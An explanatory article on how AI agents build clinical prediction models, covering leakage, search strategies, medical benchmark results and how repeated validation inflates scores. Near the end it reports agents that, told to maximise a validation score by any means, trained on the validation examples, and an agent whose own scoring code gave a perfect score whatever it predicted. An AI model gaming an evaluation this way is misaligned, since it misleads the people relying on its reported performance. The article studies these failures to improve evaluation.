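# Reliability of clinical prediction models built by AI agents: leakage, calibration, validation and expert review

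## Clinical prediction models and the agents that build them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a patient's probability of having or developing a condition, using data known at a stated time. Well-known examples include the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic and hip fractures. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how researchers should report such models, separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether it will occur later. Both kinds exist mainly to support a decision, such as whether to refer someone for more tests or start a treatment. Researchers publish thousands of these models a year. In the first 12 months of the covid-19 pandemic, they published at least 731 studies of covid-19 models.

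Until recently, people wrote the code for clinical prediction models. This can now be done by a model-building agent, an AI system that makes the modelling decisions and returns a trained prediction model. The agent is usually a large language model (LLM) that writes and runs code. It takes a table of patient data and an outcome to predict, and within hours it can build a model that runs and ranks patients by risk tolerably well on data the model did not learn from. A hospital needs much more than that before using the model's predictions in patient care.

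### What a model has to specify

A hypothetical hospital has records of 10,000 adult admissions, 200 of which (2%) ended in death in hospital. It wants to predict such deaths at admission. The population is adults admitted to this hospital as inpatients, and the outcome is death before discharge. The predictors are what the staff know at admission: age, pulse, blood pressure, previous diagnoses and the reason for admission. The prediction might inform the decision whether to give a patient a bed with continuous monitoring.

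The prediction time is the moment in care at which the model must give its estimate. Here it is admission, so the model may not use anything recorded later. Later data is easy to include by mistake because a hospital database stores the whole stay together, with a blood result from day three in the same row as the patient's age. Using that result would be leakage, because the model would learn from information that isn't available at admission.

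Changing the prediction time also changes the population. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gives agents 15 medical prediction tasks, includes one that also predicts death in hospital. That task uses data from the first 24 hours of intensive care and includes only adults whose first stay there lasts at least that long, so it excludes anyone who dies during those 24 hours. A model that performs very well on this task may still be of no use at the invented hospital's admissions desk.

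The hospital splits its 10,000 admissions into three parts. The model learns from the training set, which has 6,000 admissions and 120 deaths. The validation set has 2,000 admissions and 40 deaths, and is used to compare candidate models during development. The test set has the remaining 2,000 admissions, also with 40 deaths, and is used only once, after development ends, to estimate performance. The hospital splits the data by patient, so if a woman was admitted four times, all four admissions go into the same part. Otherwise, the model could do well on her fourth admission because it had learned from the first three.

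Collins and colleagues warn that "validation data" has two meanings. Some machine-learning researchers mean data for tuning a model, while others mean data for evaluating the finished model. The hospital's 2,000 validation admissions are for tuning, and its 2,000 test admissions are for evaluating the finished model.

### Scoring a ranking

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Six patients are enough to show how the two usual measures work:

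| Rank | Predicted risk of death | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | died |
| 2 | 20% | survived |
| 3 | 10% | died |
| 4 | 5% | survived |
| 5 | 2% | survived |
| 6 | 1% | survived |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random patient who died has a higher score than a random patient who survived. With two deaths and four survivors, there are eight pairs to compare. If one patient who died scores higher than all four survivors and the other scores higher than three, the model ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The hospital's test set has 40 deaths and 1,960 survivors, so its AUROC is calculated from 40 × 1,960 = 78,400 pairs.

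AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged patients who die) against sensitivity (the share of deaths that the model flags). A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each death in the ranked list. The deaths here are at ranks 1 and 3, where precision is 1/1 and 2/3, so the average is 0.83. Chance level is the prevalence of the outcome, 0.33 among these six patients and 0.02 in the hospital.

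When the outcome is rare, AUROC and AUPRC can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose the hospital's model flags 300 of the 2,000 test admissions and catches 30 of the 40 deaths. It has also flagged 270 of the 1,960 survivors. This false positive rate of about 14%, which AUROC uses, looks fine. But only one in ten flagged patients dies, and AUPRC reflects that low precision.

Both measures depend only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving every risk would not change them. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match observed rates. For example, of 100 patients given a 10% risk, about 10 should have the outcome. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another hospital, cohort or period.

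### The loop

For example, one real task in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark is to predict whether patients with diabetes in 130 US hospitals will return to hospital within 30 days.

1. The agent reads the task description, which gives the target, the columns, the metric (AUROC) and the format of the file to submit.
2. It inspects the data: about 81,000 labelled hospital encounters, some 11% of them followed by a readmission, and about 20,000 more without labels. The training file has a patient identifier and the test file has none.
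3. It defines the cohort and the features. Here the benchmark's designers had already fixed the cohort, so only the features were left. In a raw hospital database somebody, or something, must also write the query that settles who counts as a patient.
4. It writes code for a first, simple model.
5. It runs the code, which trains the model, and repairs whatever crashes.
6. It scores the result on a validation set that it has itself carved out of the training data.
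7. It keeps the change or discards it, thinks of another, and goes back to step 4.
8. When time runs out, it submits predictions for the unlabelled patients.

The agents had 12 hours for each attempt and no internet access. They never saw the test outcomes or a test score. Scoring took place outside their environment, after development ended.

*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), which describes one widely used agent, formulates the agent's loop as a search for s* = argmax h(s), where s is any program the agent might write and h(s) is its score, such as validation accuracy. This is slightly alarming for medicine, because anything h leaves out doesn't affect the search unless the language model happens to have learned to consider it in training.

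### Which version to change next

Agents differ mostly in step 7. The simplest approach is Autoresearch, a protocol by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Zhou and colleagues' version consists of a page of instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent first gets a deliberately simple model working from end to end. It then makes one focused change at a time, runs the result, and writes a line in a journal with the numbers and the word KEEP or REVERT. The agent keeps a change only if it beats the best validation score so far. This is greedy search, or hill-climbing, in which the agent holds one current best version and can return to an abandoned one only by reinventing it.

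AIDE keeps every version in a tree, where each node is a Python script and each branch is an attempt to improve on the script above it. It chooses its next move by a fixed rule. If there are too few first drafts, it writes another. If a script has crashed and has repair attempts left, it debugs that script. Otherwise it improves a working script, typically the best one, by making exactly one "atomic" change so that the effect can be measured. Autoresearch also makes one change at a time. Greedy and tree search differ in which version the agent may modify, not in the size of each change.

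AI Scientist v2 comes from a project to automate whole research papers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe a tree search in four stages: a minimal prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations (runs that remove a component to see whether it mattered). The best node of each stage becomes the root of the next. Within a stage, the system extends several nodes in parallel. It picks a broken node to repair with a preset probability; otherwise, an LLM chooses among the working nodes based on their scores, training curves and plots. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) adapted the system for their comparison in *FML-bench*, but they describe the choice among working nodes as simply taking the one with the best metric.

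In a hypothetical run on the hospital's data, the first script, a logistic regression, reaches a validation AUROC of 0.80, and the second, which uses boosted trees with poor default settings, reaches 0.78. Autoresearch reverts the second script and moves on, so it may never try the hour of tuning that would have raised the AUROC to 0.84. AIDE keeps the script in its search tree, but it usually improves the best node, so it will probably return to the regression too. AI Scientist v2 extends several nodes at once, which gives the boosted trees a better chance of a second try.

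The choice of search rule seems to matter less than one would think, at least outside medicine. Zou and colleagues ran six agents with the same LLM on 18 general machine-learning research tasks, and greedy Autoresearch nearly matched AI Scientist v2, with a mean normalised improvement of 0.192 against 0.193. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four search rules on competition tasks, again with one LLM, and found no significant advantage for any of them. Letting the LLM open the files and run code itself did make a large difference compared with older designs, which had it write a whole script from a summary of the data. This is mildly encouraging for clinical work, because an agent that can open the table can at least find out that a column is odd.

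### Older automation, and LLMs that skip the model

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is older than these agents. A person lists the permitted model types, preprocessing steps and ranges of settings, and an algorithm tries combinations of them. AutoPrognosis 2.0, from 2023, did this for diagnostic and prognostic models. Jiang and colleagues point out that writing the list often takes considerable expertise. The list also limits what the algorithm can try, so it cannot build a new feature from the nursing notes or rewrite its own validation procedure. An agent that searches the space of programs can do both, though it may do them badly.

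Some designs limit what the agent can do. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), the LLM may only propose candidate rules for a bedside score, written in a restricted language. Fixed statistical criteria, rather than the LLM, then determine which rules enter the final score.

Other researchers skip the trained model and have the LLM predict the outcome directly from a patient's record. Al Jorf and Shamout (2026), in *AgentRx*, compared single LLM agents with teams of them on this task. Cedar, the system in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026), used 18 months of a young patient's records to predict outcomes at 24 months, with citations to the chart. It ranked patients better than the trained models in the comparison. This approach may become a serious rival to trained models, but it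 needs a different kind of review. A model-building agent produces a program that a statistician can inspect, freeze and test on 2,000 patients in seconds. In a system like Cedar, the LLM reasons anew about every patient, so reviewers have to check the whole LLM pipeline.

### Decisions that used to be a statistician's

Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide for human modellers, begin with the aim of the model and its users, and go on to data sources, missing data, modelling options and performance. In the benchmark tasks, the aim reaches the agent as a target, a metric and some rules. Most of what follows is the agent's to settle:

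- which columns to use, and how to boil down repeated measurements
- what to do about missing values
- how to carve out a validation set, and whether to keep each patient's admissions together
- which type of model to train, with what settings, and whether to average several
- whether to give the rare deaths extra weight in training, and whether to correct the probabilities afterwards
- how to treat patients whose follow-up ended early
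- when to stop, and which version to submit

If the agent also builds the cohort, it decides who is in the study and what counts as the outcome as well.

The agents usually chose the same type of model. Zhou and colleagues found that 76% to 89% of valid runs, depending on the agent, used gradient-boosted trees, which combine small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. The agents differed more in how they validated their models. AI Scientist v2 relied on a single held-out split in 37% of its runs, compared with 4% for Codex.

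Some of the agents' decisions were plainly wrong. If a patient leaves a study alive after two years, her data are called censored, because nobody knows whether she survived the third. Eight of 79 valid submissions on tasks with such data mishandled these patients, for instance by counting them as deaths. All eight still beat the simple baseline model on the task's main score, so the score did not reveal errors that a statistician reading the code would have objected to.

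### Three current systems

*AutoHealth* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a stated objective and raw health data, with little more from the user than file paths and a short summary, and returns a trained model and a written report. Five LLM agents divide the work. One coordinates, one explores the data, one plans the experiment, one writes and runs the code, and one writes the report. Exploration, planning and coding can repeat, for up to five rounds in the published tests, with notes from each round used in the next plan. The report covers the data and the model's performance and uncertainty, and advises when to trust a prediction and when a person should review it first. Such advice is unusual, and it is the agent's account of its own model. Most of the 17 test tasks, which ranged from patient tables to audio recordings of coughs, took two to six hours.

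*AIBuildAI* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose system, though its test tasks include medical images such as tissue slides and spine scans. The system takes a task description and training data, and returns a trained model with a script that applies it to new cases. A manager agent runs several candidate solutions in parallel and chooses whether to send each one to a designer, a coder or a tuner, with no fixed search rule. A final component picks the strongest candidate or combines several.

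On one image task, detecting hidden messages in pictures, the finished program combined its models by converting each model's scores to percentile ranks across the whole test set and averaging the ranks. This is sensible for a contest that scores rankings, but it makes the output for one picture depend on which other pictures are in the batch. That is a problem in a hospital, where patients arrive one at a time.

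CARIS, presented in *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), starts earlier in the process than either. The user types a research topic, and CARIS drafts a research plan, queries the hospital database to assemble the cohort, writes the documents for the ethics board, trains the models and produces a manuscript. The user comments and asks for revisions along the way, but sees only outputs, never the patient records. The modelling itself is closer to old AutoML, with a fixed list of algorithms and some fixed rules, one of which deletes any column with more than half its values missing. In the invented hospital, that rule could remove a blood test that doctors order only for the patients who worry them, before any model could use it.

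## How agent-built models score in competitions and benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how well agents build models comes from prediction competitions. The organisers publish training data with outcomes and test data without them. Entrants submit predictions for the test data, and the organisers score these against the hidden outcomes and rank the entrants on a leaderboard. The data and leaderboards often stay online, so researchers can test an agent years later and see where it would have ranked among the people who competed.

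*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 competitions from the platform Kaggle into a benchmark for agents. An agent gets the task description, the data and 24 hours. Because Kaggle often keeps the original test outcomes secret, most tasks use a new split of the public training data. The headline score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, and in the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more.

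In 2024 the best agent tested, AIDE running OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. By August 2026, an agent running a DeepSeek model had won medals in 70.2% of them, though in only about 44% of the hardest fifth (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *ScienceFlow*). One of its medals was for grading diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, where it typically reached medal standard in about five hours. Agents are improving so fast that a result from 2025 is a poor guide to what they can do now, and several of the medical studies below used LLMs from 2025 or earlier.

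The LLMs may also have learned the winning solutions in training, since many are public. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this by rewriting all 75 task descriptions to disguise their origin. Its medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. This is reassuring for GPT-4o, but later LLMs may differ.

### Four pregnancy tasks

The DREAM challenges are academic competitions in biomedicine. In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLMs four tasks from three DREAM challenges on pregnancy. Two tasks were to estimate how many weeks a pregnancy had advanced, one from gene activity in the mother's blood and the other from chemical marks on the DNA of the placenta. The other two were to predict the risk of preterm birth (before 37 weeks) and of early preterm birth from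 the mix of bacteria in vaginal samples.

For each task, each LLM wrote one program in R and one in Python from a single prompt. The researchers then ran the code on the challenge test sets. The LLMs received no error messages or scores, so they had less feedback than an agent that can run its own code and try again.

Four of the eight LLMs produced no working program. The other four succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts in R but only 7 of 16 in Python. Some programs called for packages that do not exist, and others couldn't download the data or used variables that weren't in it. The table gives the best LLM result for each task. The two age tasks are scored by root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is roughly the typical size of a prediction error, so lower is better.

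| Task | Measure | Best LLM | Median team | Top team | Best LLM against top team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational age from blood | RMSE, weeks | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 | worse (p < 0.001) |
| Gestational age from placenta | RMSE, weeks | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 | better (p = 0.02) |
| Preterm birth | AUROC | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | no clear difference (p = 0.08) |
| Early preterm birth | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 | worse (p = 0.008) |

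The placenta result is a real win for GPT-4o. The dataset has about 350,000 measurements per sample but only about 2,000 training samples, so a model can easily fit noise. GPT-4o chose ridge regression, a linear model that reduces this risk by keeping its coefficients small. The top human team built several stages of random forests (averages of many decision trees) and also used information on pregnancy complications, which GPT-4o did not have. Neither side got any feedback from the test set.

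In the other three tasks, the conditions favoured the human teams. They learned how their models scored on the test set, and DREAM challenges typically let teams submit three to five times and keep the best result. In the two preterm birth tasks, they could also use demographic data and several samples from the same woman. The extra data may explain much of the gap between 0.59 and 0.92, but Sarwal and colleagues did not test this by giving the LLMs the same data.

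Some conditions also favoured the LLMs. The prompts named the data source, outcome, split and metric, no values were missing, and the researchers had already installed every package the programs needed. The "best LLM" was also picked from up to 16 programs per task by its score on the test set, whereas the median team was not selected this way. This selection helped less than the figure of 16 suggests, because few programs ran and several LLMs produced identical predictions. It still makes "as good as the median team" a slightly generous reading of 5.42 against 5.4 and 0.57 against 0.58.

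A single attempt is also a noisy measure of an LLM's performance. When the researchers gave o3-mini-high, the most successful LLM, the same prompts three more times, it completed the same share of tasks, but its accuracy varied because it used different model types or tuning methods.

### Students who were not allowed to code

In *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges* (Ma and Ji, 2025), 33 graduate students in a Duke University course had to solve six Kaggle tasks by instructing OpenAI's o1 or o3 in plain language. They were not allowed to program, and web search was turned off. All six tasks used tabular data; four were about human health (obesity, smoking, cirrhosis and mental health), one was about poisonous mushrooms, and one was about abalone, a sea snail.

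About 95% of the final programs produced valid predictions, and most ranked between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the human leaderboard. The top human scores were so close that a tiny difference in accuracy could change a student's rank a lot. Many mid-ranked programs were therefore nearly as accurate as the top students' programs.

Asking the LLM to criticise and revise its own work was the only prompting habit with a clear benefit. Ma and Ji tested this separately on three other LLMs with a fixed message, "The performance is not good enough. Further improve your answer." The second version beat the first in nearly 90% of cases and raised the percentile rank by 11.5% on average. A model-building agent automates this step and repeats it for hours, so an agent using the same LLM would probably have done better than these results.

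The human competition was fairly weak. These six contests were from Kaggle's "Playground" series and offered no prize money. Ma and Ji also ran o3 on six harder biomedical contests with cash prizes, on topics including blood vessels in 3D scans, brain activity in EEG recordings and the shapes of RNA molecules. In those, o3 beat only about 20% of the human entrants. The data was harder and the opponents were stronger, so the experiment can't show how much each lowered o3's ranking.

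### Medical images

Images have been much harder for agents than tables. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025) first ran three agents (AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent) on 11 medical tasks from MLE-bench, with GPT-5 as the LLM. On the easiest task, detecting cancer in a small patch of tissue, ML-Master reached an AUROC of about 0.99, above the human gold standard of 0.983. The agents fell far short of the human standard on most of the others. In outlining structures in kidney tissue, the best agent had a Dice score of 0.13, against 0.948 for people. Dice measures the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

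The researchers then gave the agents the winners' written reports for ten of the tasks. Scores rose on some and fell on others, and the agents still scored well below people. This suggests the agents had more trouble carrying out a method than thinking of one. It also suggests that leaked solutions are a smaller concern, at least for these agents, because an agent that can't use a winning method when given it would gain little from having memorised it.

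The main benchmark has 20 tasks from ten medical imaging competitions, with 24 hours for each task. The three agents had mean percentiles of 4.5%, 9.1% and 12.2%, and most of their submissions were at the 0th percentile. Kenia and colleagues compared the agents with only the top ten human entrants in each competition, or fewer where fewer scores were available, so a respectable model could score below all of them and be at the 0th percentile. The raw scores are stronger evidence that the agents did badly. On stroke lesions in MRI scans, the best of the three agents had a Dice score of 0.04, compared with 0.79 for the human reference.

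Giving the agents three days instead of one on four representative tasks helped little. Two of them still had mean percentiles of 6% and 15%. The third, R&D-Agent, reached 33%, mostly because it did well on the one task that needed no image files in the submission. Changing the LLM sometimes helped more. For example, ML-Master's Dice score on the stroke task rose from 0.00 with GPT-5 to 0.65 with Claude.

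Seven months later, these results were out of date. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, ran AMID, a team of agents designed for medical imaging, on the same 20 tasks with GPT-5.5. It produced a valid result for every task and beat the best of the three earlier agents on 19, with a tie on the last. A few of the tasks show how uneven the progress was:

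| Task | Measure | Best agent in ReX-MLE, 2025 | AMID, 2026 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline stroke lesions on MRI | Dice | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Outline the aorta on CT | Dice | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Find and diagnose abnormal teeth on X-ray | average precision | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Classify the layout of brain arteries on MRI | accuracy | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Sharpen ultrasound images | local correlation | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

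AMID matched or passed the human reference on four of the 20 tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is only approximate. The human scores come from the competitions' test sets, which remain secret, while the agents' scores come from a fresh split of the public training data. The agents also had less training data than the human teams.

Both the newer LLM and AMID's design seem to have helped. When Liu and colleagues ran the three older agents on GPT-5.5, two went from a Dice score of zero to about 0.5 on one tissue-outlining task, close to AMID's 0.56. On the dental X-rays they stayed below 0.1, while AMID scored 0.49. AMID starts with a library of standard medical imaging tools and a register of pretrained medical models, so the people who compiled these supplied part of the expertise that the older agents lacked.

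*Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (Moris and Orlando, 2026) reports more reliable ranks, but for a less independent system. The workflow, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, reads the literature, writes the code and proposes experiments. A researcher starts each step, reviews the output and launches the training runs, up to 100 per competition. Moris and Orlando submitted the final predictions to the official servers of two competitions, which scored them on the same hidden test data as the human entries. The workflow placed 6th of 15 teams on both tracks of PUMA, a competition on microscope images of tissue. On MILK10k, a skin lesion competition, it placed 31st of 125 methods that used no outside data.

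The gap to first place varied a good deal between tasks. For detecting cell nuclei, the workflow scored 0.624 and the winner 0.658 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and sensitivity. On the skin lesions, it scored 0.490 and the winner 0.609. All three models did worse on the hidden test data than on the validation data used to select them. The drop was largest for the nuclei, from 0.717 to 0.624, which may partly reflect overfitting to a validation set of 31 images. Moris and Orlando used a single random seed and give no confidence intervals, so a repeat run could easily rank a few places higher or lower.

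### Fifteen tasks with patient records

Auto-MD-bench, the October 2026 benchmark from Zhou and colleagues, is closer to the invented hospital's problem of predicting death from a table of routine records. Its 15 tasks use ten clinical datasets, with training sets of about 1,500 to more than 230,000 patients. In seven tasks, models predict when an event such as death will happen. In five they predict whether it will happen, and in three they decide every hour whether to raise a sepsis alarm. The test patients come from the same population as the training patients in ten tasks, and from another cohort, hospital or period in the other five. The overall scores don't show how well the models did on those five alone.

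Four agents (AIDE, AI Scientist v2, Codex and Autoresearch) attempted each task three times, with the test outcomes hidden. The researchers compared the agents' models with simple baselines, mostly gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks, which they trained with fixed settings and no tuning. No human teams took part.

Because the tasks use different metrics, Zhou and colleagues rescale each score m as

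s = (m − m₀) / (1 − m₀),

where m₀ is the score of an uninformative submission that makes no distinction between patients. They set any result below zero to zero. For AUROC, m₀ is 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.60. Averaged over all 15 tasks, Codex scored 0.517 and Autoresearch 0.518, compared with 0.487 for the simple baselines. Each of the two beat the baseline on 14 tasks, though often by very little:

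| Task | Measure | Simple baseline | Codex | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital after intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | AUROC | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care (eICU) | AUROC | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.874 |
| Readmission of patients with diabetes | AUROC | 0.668 | 0.682 | 0.688 |
| Sepsis alarms | utility score | 0.381 | 0.446 | 0.440 |
| All 15 tasks | rescaled mean | 0.487 | 0.517 | 0.518 |

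AIDE scored 0.474, below the baselines. AI Scientist v2 scored 0.355, largely because 12 of its 45 submissions were invalid and counted as zero. Without those, it would have scored 0.467. Up to 12 hours of automated work improved AUROC by less than 0.01 on the two intensive care tasks in the table. Two of the four agents did worse on average than a standard model with fixed settings.

The main runs all used one small LLM, Qwen3.8 Flash. Zhou and colleagues repeated the Codex runs with gpt-6-luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash and got similar primary scores, 0.517 and 0.520, which is mild evidence that a stronger LLM would not do better. Since the three LLMs come from different companies, the most likely explanation for the similar scores is that the data contains limited information about who will die or return to hospital. But Zhou and colleagues did not test the largest models, and the three LLMs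 differed a lot in calibration, which has little effect on the primary score.

### What a rank measures

A model can match the median team in a competition and still predict poorly. On preterm birth, the median team's AUROC was about 0.57, and random guessing gets 0.5. If the invented hospital used a model this weak to flag the 300 highest-risk patients of the 2,000 in its test set, it would catch about nine of the 40 deaths. This assumes that the scores of those who died and those who survived follow bell curves of equal width. Flagging 300 patients at random would catch six. The human teams' median score shows that the task was hard, and perhaps that the bacteria carry little information about preterm birth, but that doesn't make the model any more useful to a pregnant woman.

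A model can win a gold medal and still predict poorly. One medical task in MLE-bench is to predict a genetic marker of a brain tumour from MRI scans, and the human reference for that task is an AUROC of 0.600. An accurate model can also rank low when nearly every entry does well. *MLE-World* (2026), which compares ways of scoring agents, reports that on a non-medical text-processing task an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th.

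Ranks also depend on who else entered and how the organisers combine the metrics. In Kenia and colleagues' results for classifying the layout of brain arteries on CT, R&D-Agent had an accuracy of 0.28 and was at the 50th percentile, while AIDE had 0.33 and was at the 33rd. The percentile averages an agent's position over several metrics, and accuracy is only one of them. AMID later got 0.33 on the same task with a model that predicted the same layout for every scan.

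Chance also affects these scores. With 40 deaths among 2,000 test patients, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.88. A comparison between two models tested on the same patients is more precise than this, because some of the chance variation affects both, but a lead of 0.01 would still mean very little. On the preterm birth task, the difference between the top team's 0.68 and the best LLM's 0.57 was not statistically significant. The order of the top two on Auto-MD-bench depends on the measure used, since Autoresearch has the higher mean score and Codex has the better average rank across tasks.

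An agent is more likely to win a medal when it gets several attempts, even though the agent itself is no better. In Chan and colleagues' tests, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each competition and a medal on any of them counted. A hospital that had an agent build eight models would have no leaderboard to show which one was best.

For a hospital, the most serious limitation is that the organisers do much of the work before an agent starts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data, and clear metrics, whereas in real research "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem". They were writing about AI research, but the point applies at least as much to hospital data. Auto-MD-bench's designers decided which patients to include and how many hours of data a model could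 use, and they split the data by patient. They also set the sepsis label to turn positive six hours before onset and, in a cancer registry task, treated deaths from other causes as the end of follow-up.

A hospital has to make these choices itself, and a wrong one can ruin an otherwise well-built model. A leaderboard can't reveal such a mistake, because every entrant uses the same cohort, outcome and split, set by the organisers. In the invented hospital, the outcome is death before discharge, so a patient who leaves for a hospice and dies there two days later counts as a survivor. Someone has to notice this and decide whether it suits a model meant to help allocate monitored beds.

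## How repeated testing on the same data inflates a score

A hospital that builds its own model has no leaderboard, so the agent chooses among its candidate models by their scores on the validation set. Each score depends on both the model's quality and luck. With only 40 deaths in the validation set, a model can score well because it happens to predict those particular deaths well. An agent that tries many models and keeps the one with the highest score tends to keep a lucky one, whose score is higher than it would be on new patients, an excess called selection optimism.

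### The best of 100 models

Suppose every model the agent builds has a true AUROC of 0.80, meaning the AUROC it would have on an unlimited supply of similar patients. On the validation set, the scores scatter around 0.80. A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives the standard error (SE), the typical size of this scatter:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (s − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (d × s)

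Here A is the true AUROC, d is the number of deaths, s is the number of survivors, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 40 deaths and 1,960 survivors, the SE is about 0.042. Four times as many deaths would halve it, but even ten times as many survivors would barely change it.

If the agent tests k equally good models, the best score will exceed 0.80 on average by about

SE × √(1 − ρ) × m(k)

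where m(k) is the expected maximum of k random draws from a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. Luck that all the models share, such as 40 deaths that are unusually easy to predict, doesn't help one beat another.

| Models tried | m(k) | Excess if errors are independent | Excess if errors correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
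| 100 | 2.51 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

With 100 independent models, the top-scoring model would show an AUROC of about 0.91 when its true AUROC was 0.80. The last column probably fits an agent better, because agents mostly build variants of boosted trees from the same data columns. Even the excess of 0.03 in that column is larger than most of the improvements that agents made over simple baselines in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark.

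Real models also differ in quality. Suppose their true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.013, about the same as the spread that luck produces among models whose errors correlate at 0.9. The best of 100 would then score about 0.05 above the average model, and half of that lead would come from a real difference in quality. The agent is still right to choose the model with the highest score, but the hospital shouldn't treat that score as the model's true AUROC.

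Luck can also misdirect the search. At a correlation of 0.9, a change that has no real effect appears to improve the AUROC by at least 0.01 about 30% of the time. A greedy agent keeps such a change and builds on it.

### How much agents lose

In 2025, Toledo and colleagues measured how much agents lose by choosing their final submission by validation score. On the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench, they let an agent search as usual but chose its final submission by test score instead. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues report in *AIRA2* (2026) that this raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, so the agents had often built a better model than the one they submitted. The figure somewhat overstates the loss, because choosing by test score favours models that scored well on the test set by chance.

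Bad luck was only one cause. The agents in such systems often split the data themselves, differently for each model, and report their own scores, so a model can win because of an easy split or a bug. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent that stored the true outcomes as words, while its scoring function was written for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function returned a perfect score whatever the model predicted. A search that uses such a score to choose models will rank that model best until time runs out.

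In AIRA2, the researchers' own agent, a separate program, not the agents that write the code, scores each model. The system splits the labelled data once, at random, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. The agents never see the outcomes in the last two parts, and the program returns only each model's score on the search data. When the search ends, the system chooses the model with the best score on the final part.

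On 30 competitions, AIRA2 reached a mean percentile of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. A version whose agents scored themselves did not improve with the extra time, reaching 56.8 and then 56.3. With the new protocol, choosing by test score would have added only about 4 percentile points. That gap isn't directly comparable with the earlier one in medal rates, but most of the problem seems to be gone.

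Making the final choice on the search data, where the agents had spent three days trying to improve their scores, worked almost as well as making it on separate data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier agents suffered from inconsistent, noisy scoring and had not memorised their validation data. They add that real overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

AIRA2 improved more on some tasks than on others. In forecasting lung function in pulmonary fibrosis, a task with fewer than 200 training patients, it stayed between the 10th and 14th percentiles from hour 3 to hour 72. A very small validation set is one possible reason.

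### The case that agents overfit little

Heavy reuse of validation data often does little harm, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) proposes that this is because successful modelling strategies can be described briefly. An expert could build a model from the description "shallow boosted trees, slow learning rate, average five of them", which has almost no room for information about which validation patients died. If the validation data can influence the final model only through a short message like this, only a limited number of models could result, and it's unlikely that any of them has a badly misleading score.

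Their bound makes this exact. If there are M possible messages and n validation cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between the validation score and the true score is at most

√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

for every one of the M models. The bound applies to measures that average over cases, such as accuracy, and not directly to AUROC.

To test the idea, the researchers had one Claude agent search for a good model using validation scores. A second agent compressed the strategy into a note of 32 or 64 tokens (word fragments), and a third tried to rebuild the model from only this note and the training data. Across eight datasets, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points where the first agent had improved on its best score. Agents given an empty note only matched the first agent's starting point, so the notes carried the useful information.

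In another experiment, the searching agent saw only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, the agents did at least as well with this one-bit "ladder" feedback as with full scores. Validation scores differed from scores on fresh data by 0 to 1.9 percentage points on the five datasets where this was measured.

The agents overfitted badly when the researchers showed them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. The agents had usually trained on the validation examples. A 128-token note failed to reproduce the validation score at all 38 of these points, as the theory predicts, and at 6 of the other 64.

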